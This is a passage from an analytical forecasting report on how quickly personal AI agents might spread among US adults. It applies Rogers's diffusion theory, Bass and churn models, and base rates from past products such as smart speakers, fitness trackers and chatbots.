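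A more direct test could use Parfitt and Collins's idea of repeat buying. Researchers could survey people who have used an agent to dispute a bill, asking whether they have had another bill to dispute since and, if so, whether they used the agent again. That would separate people who have given up on agents from people who haven't needed one again.

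## Projecting how fast use spreads

Retention curves cover only people who have already started using an agent. To forecast the share of adults who will be everyday users in late 2028, a forecaster also has to estimate how many people will start, and when. Researchers call the spread of new products and practices diffusion. Forecasters can use diffusion models to calculate how fast agents would have to spread to reach 20% of adults, but a few years of data on a new product are very little help in predicting where its growth will stop.

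### Rogers's categories and attributes

The best-known theory comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), he divides adopters of something new into five categories by how early they start. The first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority, and the last 16% laggards.

The adopter categories are shares of the people who eventually adopt, who may be far fewer than the whole population. If every US adult eventually became an everyday user of agents, the main question's 20% threshold would fall just after the early adopters. If only half did, it would fall 40% of the way through the eventual users, well into the early majority. Nobody knows how many people will eventually adopt agents, or therefore which category today's users belong to, so the categories are little help in forecasting.

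Rogers also lists five attributes that affect how quickly an innovation spreads. The ratings below are rough judgments about personal agents at the end of 2026.

| Attribute | Meaning | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | How much better it seems than what people do now | Medium | An agent can save an hour on a refund claim, but many errands take only minutes and the owner may need to check the result |
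| Compatibility | How well it fits people's values, habits and needs | Low to medium | It works with apps people already have, but many don't want software to spend their money |
| Complexity | How hard it is to understand and use | Medium | Giving an instruction is easy, but deciding what the agent may do without asking is not |
| Trialability | How easily people can try it on a small scale | High | ChatGPT Plus subscribers can try a dot at no extra cost, starting with tasks that are easy to undo |
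| Observability | How visible the results are to other people | Low | A moved appointment looks the same whoever moved it |

Relative advantage depends heavily on reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that an organization could require minimum levels of consistency and predictability before it moves a customer-service agent from a pilot into real use. Households have no such procedure and will judge an agent by its first few tasks, so one email sent to the wrong person could outweigh ten successful refunds.

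Personal agents have limited compatibility with current habits, because most people don't yet use AI in ways that resemble delegation. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports a late-2025 poll in which 58% of past-week AI users had used it to look up information and 32% had used it for help with writing. People who use AI this way might be glad to delegate, but they would have to form a new habit.

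Rogers gives no formula for combining the ratings, so they can't be added up into a forecast. They are more relevant to how fast agents will spread than to how many people will end up using them.

### Two reasons for giving up

Rogers defines discontinuance as the decision to drop an innovation after adopting it, and describes two main kinds. In replacement, people drop it for something better, as they dropped slide rules for pocket calculators. In disenchantment, they drop it because it disappointed them. Both kinds reduce one company's user count, but someone who leaves dots for Muse can still be an everyday user of agents, while someone who goes back to phoning the dentist is not. The reported complaints about ChatGPT Agent's speed and purpose suggest disenchantment.

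Late adopters seem more likely to give up an innovation. Rogers cites a study of Ohio farmers in which the discontinuance rate was 14% among innovators and early adopters, 27% in the early majority, 34% in the late majority and 40% among laggards. With Rogers's standard category sizes, the overall rate would be 29%, about twice the rate among the first to adopt. *Understanding Post-Adoption Behavior in the Context of Online Services* (Parthasarathy and Bhattacherjee, 1998) found that later adopters who quit an online service were more likely to be disenchanted than to have found something better. This is one more reason to expect lower retention among later owners of dots than among the first.

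In a more recent UK study, *Rejection of innovations*, Vrain, Wilson and Andrews surveyed 995 people in 2019 and again in late 2020 about 16 digital products and services, including car clubs, meal kits and smart heating. Each person answered questions about one of them. Of the 350 people who said they were using theirs in 2019, 168 (48%) had stopped by the second survey. Services lost more users than products did, possibly because people had invested less money in them. Stopping was also more common when the experience fell short of expectations and when people knew few other users, which is a concern for agents because their work is hard for others to see. The 48% may be too high, since anyone who wrongly claimed to be a user in 2019 and answered correctly in 2020 would count as having stopped.

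Some people who reject an innovation never adopt it, and they may be right. In 1954 Rogers interviewed an Iowa farmer who rejected new agricultural chemicals because they killed earthworms and songbirds, and classified him as a laggard. After regulators banned several of those chemicals, Rogers wrote that the farmer now looked like a "superinnovator" in organic farming. People who won't let an agent read their email may also have good reasons, and a forecaster shouldn't assume that they will eventually change their minds.

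### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass published an equation for how adoption grows. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. For each person who hasn't, the hazard of adopting (the chance per unit of time) is

p + qF.

Here p stands for outside influences such as advertising, and q for the influence of existing users. Peres, Muller and Mahajan point out in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models* (2010) that q can include more than word of mouth. People may copy others for status, or a product may become more useful as more people have it. Agents could become more useful in this way if clinics and stores made their websites easier for agents to use once enough customers had one.

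Because a share 1 − F has yet to adopt, F grows at the rate

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

Dividing both sides by (p + qF)(1 − F) and integrating from F = 0 at launch gives (p + qF)/(1 − F) = p × e^((p+q)t). Solving for F gives

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t)).

This is an S-shaped curve. The number of new adopters per year peaks at time ln(q/p)/(p + q).

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) combined 213 applications from 15 articles. The average values were p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, with time in years. With these values, 4% of eventual adopters have adopted after one year, 15% after three, 33% after five and 81% after ten. New adoptions peak after 6.2 years.

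If adoption of agents, defined here as everyday use, began with OpenAI's Operator in January 2025, the average curve would reach 5.9% of its ceiling by mid-2026 and 22% by late 2028. Everyday use would therefore grow 3.8-fold between those dates, from 1% to 3% of adults to about 4% to 11%. If adoption began with AutoGPT in March 2023, the period of fastest relative growth would already be over, and everyday use would reach only 2% to 7%. If it began with Muse in September 2026, the curve would be at 10% of its ceiling by late 2028. Even if every adult eventually became an everyday user, that would be only 10% of adults, which is too low.

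Agents would therefore have to spread faster than the average product to go from 2% of adults in mid-2026 to 20% in late 2028. With a ceiling of 60% and p still at 0.03, q would have to be about 0.8, twice the average.

Agents could spread faster than the Bass model projects. Bass designed it for durable goods such as appliances, which people have to buy. OpenAI can offer an agent to a billion people who already use ChatGPT, which could produce a jump in use that the model's smooth curve doesn't allow for. On the other hand, products that fail early rarely leave enough data to fit a curve, so the published averages for the model come mostly from successes and may overstate how fast agents will spread.

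Researchers also disagree about what q measures. Peres and colleagues describe a rival school that attributes the S-curve to people adopting at different times as prices fall, because their incomes, needs and patience differ. On that view, offering dots on a cheaper plan would spread them more than recommendations from friends would. This matters for forecasts because companies can cut prices overnight, while recommendations take time to build up.

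### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

The calculation above assumed a ceiling of 60%. The ceiling is hard to estimate from the first few years of data because very different ceilings can produce nearly the same early figures. The two curves in this invented example show the share of adults who have adopted an agent.

| Years since launch | Ceiling of 20% (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) | Ceiling of 60% (p = 0.01, q = 0.34) |
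|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 16.3% | 28.7% |
| 15 | 19.4% | 50.6% |

After three years, the two curves are identical to one decimal place. After five, they differ by only about one standard error for a survey of 2,000 people. But only one of the products ever reaches 20% of adults, and it passes that level well before year ten.

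The estimates also tend to put the ceiling too low and q too high. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, note that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have already adopted by the last date in the data. When they fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations, each 10% rise in observed penetration raised the estimated ceiling by about 5% and lowered the estimate of q by about 10%. Even in simulations where the Bass model was exactly right, the usual fitting method could put the ceiling 20% too low and q 30% too high. The estimates drifted more when the model was more flexible.

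A forecaster can't correct for this by adding 20% to the ceiling. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the estimates can drift the opposite way, depending on how skewed the diffusion curve is.

A curve fitted to a few survey results can underestimate how far AI use will spread. Epoch AI reported that the share of US registered voters using AI tools at least once or twice a week rose from 36.5% in early summer 2025 to 37.0% later that summer and 38.9% in November. A curve fitted to those three points would probably level off near 40%, well below the 65% that SSRS found the following May. Differences in method probably don't explain the whole gap.

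It is safer to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as how many adults have enough suitable errands to use an agent three days a week. The Bass curve can then help estimate how quickly use will approach that ceiling.

### Adding churn

The basic Bass model counts people who have ever adopted, while the main question counts current users. Libai, Muller and Peres (2009), in *The Diffusion of Services*, extended the model to allow for people who leave. Let N be the number of current users, m the number of potential users, and δ the share of users who give up the service each year. Then

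dN/dt = p(m − N) + q(1 − δ)(N/m)(m − N) − δN.

The first term is people who join because of outside influence, and the second is people who join because of other users. Only users who stay recommend the service, so q is multiplied by 1 − δ. The last term is people who leave. They return to the pool of potential users and may rejoin.

Growth stops when as many people leave as join. Setting dN/dt to zero and writing Q for q(1 − δ) and b for Q − p − δ, the highest share of potential users that the service can have at once is

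N/m = (b + √(b² + 4pQ)) / (2Q).

The table gives this ceiling for p = 0.03, at the average q and at the faster q that agents would need.

| Yearly churn (δ) | Ceiling, q = 0.38 | Ceiling, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 16% | 57% | 77% |
| 30% | 24% | 51% |
| 50% | 8% | 16% |

Churn lowers the ceiling by much more than the share of users who leave each year, because users leave every year and fewer remain to attract new ones. If half of all users stopped using agents each year, everyday use could never reach 20% of adults in this model, even with the faster q and every adult a potential user. In the UK surveys, 48% of users stopped over about 15 months, which is roughly 41% a year. At the average p and q, that rate would put the ceiling at 12%.

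The model applies the same churn rate, δ, to everyone, although new users usually leave faster than settled ones. Estimating δ from ChatGPT Agent's losses in its first months would therefore make the forecast too pessimistic. One remedy is to count people as adopters only after three months of use and estimate δ from how quickly they leave after that. The pool of potential users, m, would then have to exclude people who would only try an agent briefly.

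Libai and colleagues fitted two models to three US services, one that ignored churn (customers leaving) and one that included it. Ignoring churn made the estimated number of potential users too low by 18% for cell phones, 22% for online banking and 48% for cable television. This may not matter for forecasting whether agents will last, since the lower figure is the number of people who would be using the service at one time. But it would matter if agents got better at keeping users, because a ceiling estimated from today's agents could then rise. The researchers calculated that online banking would have gained about 8.9 million subscribers if yearly churn had fallen from 16% to 5%.

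In the fits that ignored churn, q was 0.17 for cable, 0.36 for cell phones and 0.55 for online banking, all well below the 0.8 that agents would need.

### Novelty followed by usefulness

With or without churn, these curves only rise from launch. They can't describe a product that draws a crowd and then shrinks, as ChatGPT Agent reportedly did. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, propose a model of agent adoption that can. It adds together people who are there for the novelty and people who find the agent useful:

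A(t) = N₀e^(−αt) + U(1 − e^(−βt)).

N₀ is the number of users the launch attracts, and α is the rate at which that group shrinks. U is the number of users the agent's usefulness can eventually support, and β is the rate at which use approaches that level.

At launch, use changes at the rate βU − αN₀. If αN₀ is larger than βU, more people are leaving than arriving, and use falls at first. If α is also larger than β, the novelty wears off faster than useful adoption slows down, and use later recovers. Use is lowest at time ln(αN₀/(βU))/(α − β). If both inequalities are reversed, use rises above its long-run level and then falls back.

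In an invented example, an agent launches with 4 million users, α is 0.5 a month, U is 6 million and β is 0.05 a month. Use falls 59% to 1.6 million after about four months, then grows for years, passing 4 million again in month 22. If U is instead 1.5 million and β is 0.2 a month, useful adoption starts at the same pace. Use after two months is 2.0 million in both cases, but after two years it is 4.2 million in the first and 1.5 million in the second. A steep early fall is therefore compatible with either outcome, and, as with the Bass model, the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

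There is little evidence for the model. Alpay and Alpay fitted it to a made-up series of 21 points and to 40 observations over 78 weeks from one unnamed company, where 1,200 workers had a document-analysis tool. They report that use at the company reached a low point in week 18, but putting their published estimates into their formula gives a low point in week 5, less than 1% below the starting level. The company also changed the tool from a chat window to one built into existing software, and later to an agent, so use may have recovered because the product changed.

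Their third dataset comes from a 12-week trial that randomly gave 850 users a tool with low, medium or high integration into the software they already used. The estimated β was 0.12 a week with low integration and 0.24 with high. If this difference held for households, it would favor agents inside ChatGPT or WhatsApp over separate apps. But this was a single workplace trial, and the published code reproduces only the made-up data.

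### Is there a chasm?

The consultant Geoffrey Moore argued in 1991 that new technologies often stall between the early adopters and the early majority, a gap Moore called the chasm. Business Queensland's *Categories of customers* describes Moore's early adopters as visionaries who want revolutionary change and accept high risks, and the early majority as pragmatists who prefer evolution. Pragmatists want to hear from other pragmatists that a product works, but at first no pragmatists have used it.

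In the fifth edition of his book, Rogers wrote that past research does not support the idea of a chasm between adopter categories, as quoted in Legal Evolution's *Crossing the Chasm and the Hype Cycle, Part III* (2017). He held that willingness to try new things varies continuously, with "no sharp breaks or discontinuities" between categories.

However, growth can stall without a sharp break. Suppose enthusiasts take up an agent at 5 million, 3 million, 1 million and 0 a year over four years, while everyone else copies existing users and joins at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 million a year. Total new users fall from 5.5 million in the first year to 4 million and then 3 million, before rising back to 4 million. A two-group model like this fits 33 sets of past adoption data better than the standard one-group model. Peres and colleagues count these temporary slumps in growth, which researchers call saddles,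 among the most influential topics in recent diffusion research.

The evidence that slumps occur is therefore better than the evidence for Moore's explanation of them. Rogers's objection also has a weakness, because researchers are less likely to have studied the spread of products that stalled and disappeared. If many products failed at Moore's chasm, the research Rogers relied on might have missed most of them.

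If half of US adults eventually became everyday users of agents, the chasm would come at about 8% of adults. A forecaster who saw growth stop there in 2027 couldn't tell from the count alone whether it had paused or reached its limit. Asking non-users why they hadn't started would help. If most said they were waiting to hear from someone they trusted, growth would be more likely to resume than if most said they had nothing to delegate.

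## Choosing past products for comparison

Forecasters can start with how often older, heavily publicized products became everyday habits, because early figures for agents can't show where growth will stop. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to serve as a starting estimate. The base rate is the share of those cases that had the outcome in question. If 2 of 12 comparable products became everyday habits, the forecast starts near 17%, and evidence about agents then moves it up or down.

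The division takes seconds. Choosing the cases is much harder, and reasonable people can choose ones that give very different answers.

### Fixing the rules before counting

A forecaster should define the outcome, the time allowed for it and the rule for including products before looking up how any of them turned out. Otherwise it is too easy to leave out products whose results are unwelcome.

Following the main question, a product meets the standard if at least 20% of US adults used it on three or more days a week and still did a year later. Few old surveys measured exactly that, so some cases need judgment. The first deciding survey will take place in late 2028, almost four years after OpenAI released Operator, so it makes sense to count both the products that ever met the standard and those that first reached 20% within four years of their first mass-market version. To be included, a consumer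 product must have drawn heavy publicity in its early years, whatever happened to it later. The twelve cases below fit this rule, though many others would too.

### Fads, slow successes and fast ones

Clubhouse, an app for live audio conversations, had one of the steepest falls. The app-data firm Sensor Tower estimated 9.6 million downloads in February 2021 and fewer than one million in April. These figures don't measure how many earlier users stayed.

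Pokémon Go did better than its reputation suggests, as it kept making money for years after its early drop in players. The audience-measurement firm comScore counted 28.5 million daily players in the United States at the peak in July 2016 and about 5 million at the end of December, a fall of 82%. Even the peak audience was equal to only about 11% of US adults, and many of the players were children.

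Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and a small display, never reached a mass audience. Google sold it to testers for $1,500 from 2013 and stopped consumer sales in January 2015. Virtual-reality headsets have sold much better, but most owners rarely use them. In a spring 2023 survey by the investment bank Piper Sandler, 29% of US teenagers had a headset. Of those owners, 4% used theirs daily and 14% weekly, so at most about 5% of teenagers used one every week, seven years after the first Oculus Rift went on sale.

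Fitness trackers show that losing many early users doesn't necessarily mean a product will fail. In 2013 the consultancy Endeavour Partners found that one in ten US adults owned a tracker, and that more than half of those who had ever owned one no longer used it. Yet in June 2019, 21% of US adults told Pew that they regularly wore a fitness tracker or smartwatch. Reaching that level took about ten years, a steady supply of new buyers and a better product.

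Smartphones spread much faster. Pew found that 35% of US adults had one in May 2011, four years after the first iPhone, and 81% had one in early 2019. But people had been buying BlackBerry phones for years before the iPhone, and smartphones would miss the four-year limit if the count started with those.

Web search took longer to become part of everyday life than most people remember. The first web search engines appeared about ten years before 2004, when Pew found that 30% of internet users used a search engine on a typical day. By 2012, 59% did. Because about 63% of adults were online in 2004 and about 80% in 2012, that was 19% and 47% of all adults.

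Robot vacuums are the only physical product here that does a chore unsupervised, so in that respect they are closer to agents than smartphones are. iRobot, which launched the Roomba in 2002 and sold more than 50 million robots worldwide, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, but people kept buying its rivals' vacuums. A company's failure is therefore weak evidence that its kind of product has failed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) found that fewer adults had vacuums with AI features than had smart speakers. Someone who sets a cleaning schedule once and forgets about it also hands over no new task in later weeks, so robot vacuums probably don't meet the standard.

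### Voice assistants

The past products most similar to personal agents are voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which Amazon launched in 2014 on its Echo speaker. Owners gave Alexa instructions in ordinary language, and it could act in other companies' services. According to Popular Science's *Alexa, why are you losing so much money?*, Amazon hoped to make money by getting people to order everything from laundry detergent to games consoles through the speakers. The Information (2018) reported forecasts that voice shopping would reach $40 billion a year within a few years. In Amazon Pay's *Embrace voice as an integral part of your commerce strategy*, Amazon promoted voice to merchants as easy and fast, since people speak about twice as fast as they type.

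Smart speakers spread widely. In 2018, 18% of US adults owned one, according to PhoneArena's *New report shows that only 18% of adults in the U.S*, and by February 2026 Pew Research Center put the share at roughly a third. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a higher figure, half of US households with internet, but it includes smart displays and counts households instead of people. Growth may be over for now, as TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts a 6% fall in worldwide shipments of speakers and displays this year.

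Most Alexa owners kept using it for something. *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?* (Anand, 2021) reported internal Amazon data showing that in some years 15% to 25% of new Alexa users were inactive by their second week. At least three-quarters were therefore still active, although the article treated the data as a sign of weakness. Amazon disputed many of the figures in the documents, and *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* (2021) reported the company's claim that the vast majority of customers were active a month later and beyond.

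A rough calculation also suggests regular use. Popular Science puts Alexa's traffic in 2018 at about a billion interactions a week, and The Information put sales at about 50 million devices. That is about 20 interactions per device per week, or three a day. Brause and Blank's *Externalised Domestication* cites a 2018 study in which the median household gave its speaker 4.1 commands a day.

Most of those commands were simple. In a survey that Morris (2018) describes, 70% of users played music, 64% asked about the weather and 53% asked random questions, but only 17% ordered food and 16% researched flights or hotels. *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019) examined about 259,000 commands from the logs of 170 devices and found that people mostly asked for music, searches and control of household devices such as lights. According to an Amazon memo, within three hours new users had found half of the features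 they would ever use. Amazon said the memo was old and no longer accurate. If people form habits anywhere near that fast with agents, someone whose first task is a restaurant booking may never think to ask the agent to claim a refund.

#### Voice apps and purchases

Other companies built voice apps for the speakers (Amazon calls them skills). These came closer to delegation, since a person could use one to order a pizza or call a car. Fortune's *Amazon Echo and Google Home Face Hurdles in Voice App Retention* (2017) reports an estimate by the analytics company VoiceLabs that someone who tried a voice app had only a 3% chance of still using it in the second week. ETCentric's *Alexa, Google Assistant Beset by Zombie Apps, Low Retention* compares this with 13% for Android apps and 11% for iPhone apps after one week. By September, the figure for voice apps had risen above 6%, according to *Voice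 App Retention Doubled In 9 Months According to VoiceLabs Data* (2017), but this was still only about half the rate for ordinary phone apps.

Purchases were rarer still. Two people briefed on Amazon's internal figures told The Information that about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice in the first seven months of 2018. About 90% of those buyers didn't try again. If each device had one user, about a million people bought something by voice and about 100,000 of them tried again. Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018) reports that Amazon disputed the figures but offered no others.

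Surveys from the same year found far more buyers. In a comScore survey cited in Statista's *Alexa, I Don't Trust You To Be My Shopping Assistant*, three in ten owners had placed an order with their speaker at least once. Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Memo* (2018) cites another survey in which 21.2% of all adults had made a voice purchase, though more than half of those buyers had used a smartphone. The gap exists partly because the surveys asked whether people had *ever* bought anything. Some respondents may also have counted other things as purchases, since 20% of Alexa owners had used its wider shopping features. Regular buying was rare even in surveys. Carpenter's *Alexa, why is your department shrinking?* (2022) cites one from 2020 in which 2% of respondents used voice shopping regularly and 63% had no interest in it.

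People rarely bought things through smart speakers, for several reasons. Slashdot's *Amazon Alexa Is a 'Colossal Failure'* quotes the explanation that few people trust an AI to spend their money, or want to buy something without seeing a picture or reading reviews. Statista names security as the biggest worry. Long and Chilton (2023) interviewed people about why they didn't use their smart speakers more and identified four main problems: slow input and output, an inability to handle complex tasks, difficulty finding out what the speaker could do, and wrong ideas about how it worked.

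Agents solve some of these problems because they can handle tasks with many steps and show a picture and a price before the owner approves a purchase. But subscribers to ChatGPT Agent reportedly didn't know what to use it for, much as speaker owners struggled to find useful features. Distrust also remains. In a YouGov survey, 56% of Americans said they wouldn't let an AI shop for them, which is close to the 63% who had no interest in voice shopping in 2020, though the questions differed.

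Amazon's newer assistant, Alexa for Shopping, may be a fairer test, because people use it inside a store where they can see the products. Wassel (2026), in *Amazon customers are embracing Alexa for Shopping*, reports that its active users nearly doubled in a year. By October, more than 400 million customers had used it in the previous 12 months, according to Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*. But that total presumably includes people who asked it only one question, and neither figure measures how many people let the assistant complete a purchase. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that few customers do much shopping through outside agents, because it is no more convenient than going directly to a store. Amazon had blocked Muse from its site about a month earlier, so it has a commercial interest in that view. His explanation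 is still plausible, since voice orders also had to compete with a one-click button.

Carpenter reports that Amazon's devices unit had been losing more than $5 billion a year, yet Amazon kept Alexa going. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that agents will vanish by 2028 just because they lose money.

### Chatbots as the counterexample

Anyone who relied on Alexa's history in 2023 would have badly underestimated chatbots. Sherwood News' *Enough talk* reported that ChatGPT's website had 97 million visitors in May of that year, but that in June traffic fell by more than 7% and new users by almost a third. The article suggested that the novelty might be wearing off. If the audience had kept shrinking by 7% a month, it would have been about 41 million a year later. Instead, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reported 700 million weekly users in 2025.

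The 7% dip in ChatGPT's web traffic may have had other causes. Schools were closing for the summer, and OpenAI had released an iPhone app in May, whose users don't appear in web traffic. Web traffic and app use also differed in late 2025, when Epoch AI found that ChatGPT's web traffic had been flat since September, although people were spending about 6% longer in the app than in March. In any case, ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users, and recovery from a 7% dip is very weak evidence that an agent can recover from a loss that large.

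#### What household surveys found

Bick, Blandin and Deming have surveyed American adults aged 18 to 64 about generative AI since 2024. The share who said they used it, however rarely, rose every quarter, from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, 2026).

The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, an early version of the researchers' paper, gives more detail on frequency. It put overall use in August 2024 at 39.4%, lower than the current series does for the same quarter. Outside work, 32.7% used generative AI, 25.9% had used it in the past week, and 6.4% had used it every day that week. The share who used it on three or more days must have been between 6.4% and 25.9%.

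ChatGPT and Operator can be compared at roughly the same age. ChatGPT was 21 months old in August 2024, when 6.4% of adults used generative AI tools every day outside work. Operator was about 18 months old in mid-2026, when an estimated 1% to 3% of adults were everyday users of agents. Generative AI tools therefore had at least two to six times as large a share of regular users, since the 6.4% leaves out people who used them regularly but not daily. The two figures cover slightly different age ranges, but the difference is too small to explain the gap, so agents are spreading more slowly than chatbots did.

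Chatbots probably reached 20% about three years after ChatGPT's launch, since NORC found that 21% of adults used AI daily for personal activities in November 2025. Whether they meet the full standard depends on surveys from about a year later, but they very likely do, because frequent use grew during 2026.

Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026* predicts that generative AI will grow much faster than smartphones did. It compares two figures: 38% of US online adults had used generative AI three years after ChatGPT launched, and 68% of consumers had a smartphone as their main phone eight years after the iPhone launched. But the 38% includes anyone who asked a free chatbot one question, so the report is comparing people who had at least tried generative AI with people who had made smartphones part of their everyday lives.

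#### Whether chatbot users stayed

In its summary of *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI says that user cohorts increased their activity over time, which it attributes to better models and to people discovering new uses. This would be strong evidence of lasting use if it refers to each cohort's total activity, because the people who stayed would have increased their use enough to make up for everyone who left. It would be weaker evidence if it refers to activity per remaining user, since light users tend to leave first, which raises the average.

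A gloomier news summary of the study on Slashdot says that long-term users' activity had been flat since June 2025 and that almost all recent growth came from new sign-ups. But Chatterji and colleagues' data end in July 2025, so they cover at most two months of this plateau, during the summer holidays.

As with the Codex and Comet figures, a change in who uses a chatbot can look like a change in how people use it. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examined conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that trends across all users reflected differences between people who had started at different times, rather than similar changes in how individuals used it.

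Data from independent panels suggest that ChatGPT kept its users unusually well. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) reports estimates by the data company Yipit that 50% of ChatGPT's desktop users were still using it in month 12, compared with 25% for Google's Gemini. Among paying users, the figures were 68% and 57%. Both writers work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but the low figure for Gemini makes the numbers look less promotional.

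ChatGPT's daily users were 36% of its monthly users, so the average monthly user was active about 2.5 days a week. ChatGPT is the most successful chatbot and can help with almost anything, so an agent used mainly for errands would have trouble matching that frequency.

ChatGPT's success also didn't carry over to everything OpenAI released. OpenAI's video app Sora had more than 12 million downloads, but Moore and Moore cite an estimate that fewer than 8% of users still used it after 30 days, compared with over 30% for top consumer apps. They also judged that none of the new features OpenAI had added to ChatGPT that year had really caught on. Offering an agent to a billion chatbot users makes it easy for them to try it, but these cases suggest that it does much less to keep them using it.

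### The base rate under three definitions

The table shows the earlier and later figures for all twelve products. The two right-hand columns show whether each product ever met the standard and whether it first reached 20% within four years.

| Product | Earlier figure | Later figure | Time between | Ever met standard? | Within four years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clubhouse | 9.6 million downloads in a month | Under 1 million | 2 months | No | No |
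| Pokémon Go | 28.5 million US daily players | 5 million | 5 months | No | No |
| Google Glass | On sale to testers (2013) | Consumer sales stopped (2015) | 2 years | No | No |
| Virtual-reality headsets | First Oculus Rift (2016) | At most 5% of teenagers used one weekly (2023) | 7 years | No | No |
| Third-party voice apps | Everyone who tried one | 3% active in the second week | 1 week | No | No |
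| Buying by voice | 30% of speaker owners had ever ordered (2018) | 2% of respondents used it regularly (2020) | 2 years | No | No |
| Robot vacuums | First Roomba (2002) | Under a third of adults had one with AI features (2026) | 24 years | Probably not | No |
| Smart speakers | 18% of adults owned one (2018) | About a third (2026) | 8 years | Unclear | No |
| Fitness trackers and smartwatches | 10% of adults owned a tracker (2013) | 21% regularly wore either (2019) | 6 years | Yes | No |
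| Web search | 19% of adults on a typical day (2004) | 47% (2012) | 8 years | Yes | No |
| Smartphones | 35% of adults (2011) | 81% (2019) | 8 years | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbots | 45% of adults under 65 used generative AI (2024) | 62% (2026) | Nearly 2 years | Very likely | Very likely |

Smart speakers are the hardest product to classify. About a third of adults have one, so to meet the standard, roughly 60% of owners would have to use theirs on three or more days a week. The number of commands people gave makes this plausible, but most of those commands were too simple to qualify as delegation. The base rates below count chatbots, but not smart speakers, as having met the standard.

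| Which past products count as similar? | Cases | Ever met standard | Within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any heavily publicized consumer product | All twelve | 4 of 12 (33%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Products that carry out tasks for their owner | Voice apps, buying by voice, robot vacuums | 0 of 3 (0%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| General-purpose products that improved quickly | Virtual-reality headsets, web search, smartphones, chatbots | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

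All three definitions are defensible, but they give four-year base rates ranging from 0% to 50%. Forecasters who think the success of agents depends mainly on people's willingness to let a machine act for them will prefer the products that carry out tasks, while those who think people eventually adopt capable software will prefer the products that improved quickly.

None of the three products that carry out tasks met the standard, but three cases are too few to show that agents have no chance. Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so if k of n cases succeeded, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This gives four-year estimates of 21% (3/14) for all twelve products, 20% (1/5) for those that carry out tasks, and 50% (3/6) for those that improved quickly.

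The rule assumes that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases. With only three or four cases, this assumption affects the answer about as much as the evidence does. Voice apps and voice purchases also ran on the same speakers in the same homes, so together they provide closer to one case's worth of evidence than two.

### How the choice of cases biases the result

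People remember successes and spectacular flops better than products that quietly disappeared. Facebook's assistant M, which took requests by text message and could book restaurants and buy gifts, would have been an excellent comparison. Facebook offered it to a small group of users in 2015 and closed it in 2018. The Humane AI Pin, a wearable assistant, went on sale in 2024 and stopped working in February 2025. If the list of twelve missed eight failures like these, the four-year base rate would be 2 of 20, or 10%, and the rule of succession would give 14%. A better method would be to take an old list, such as a magazine's best gadgets of 2014, and check what happened to every product on it.

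Hindsight also affects which products seem similar. It is clear now that smartphones improved quickly and smart speakers didn't, but in 2018 many people expected speakers to change how everyone shopped. A forecaster then might well have put Alexa in the fast-improving group, which would have lowered the group's four-year rate from 2 of 4 to 2 of 5. A fair comparison groups products using only what people could have known when each product was as old as agents are today.

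The list also mixes single products with whole categories. Smartphones count as a success if any company's phones catch on, while Pokémon Go has to succeed on its own. The main question concerns all personal agents, so categories are the better comparison. Replacing Pokémon Go with mobile games, which would almost certainly meet the standard, raises the share that ever met it from 4 of 12 to 5 of 12, or 42%. Including single products therefore makes the outlook for agents seem worse than it is, while leaving out forgotten failures makes it seem better.

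Forecasts for free software based on hardware tend to underestimate how many people will try it and overestimate how many will keep using it. The price of a speaker or headset limits how many people try one, but those who buy it are keener to use it. A speaker also stays on the kitchen counter as a reminder. Software costs little or nothing to try and is easy to forget, as Sora's figures suggest. A forecaster could therefore use trial rates from free software such as chatbots to estimate how many people will try agents, but should be wary of using retention rates from speakers to predict how many will keep using them.

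Agents are also improving much faster than most of these products did. Alexa in 2018 could not have compared three insurance policies and filled in the forms, so its record is weak evidence of how many people would have delegated that. But better models help only with problems caused by weak models, such as failed tasks and perhaps eventually distrust, if people see fewer mistakes. They don't give people more errands to delegate, and they do less for someone who has no idea what to ask for.

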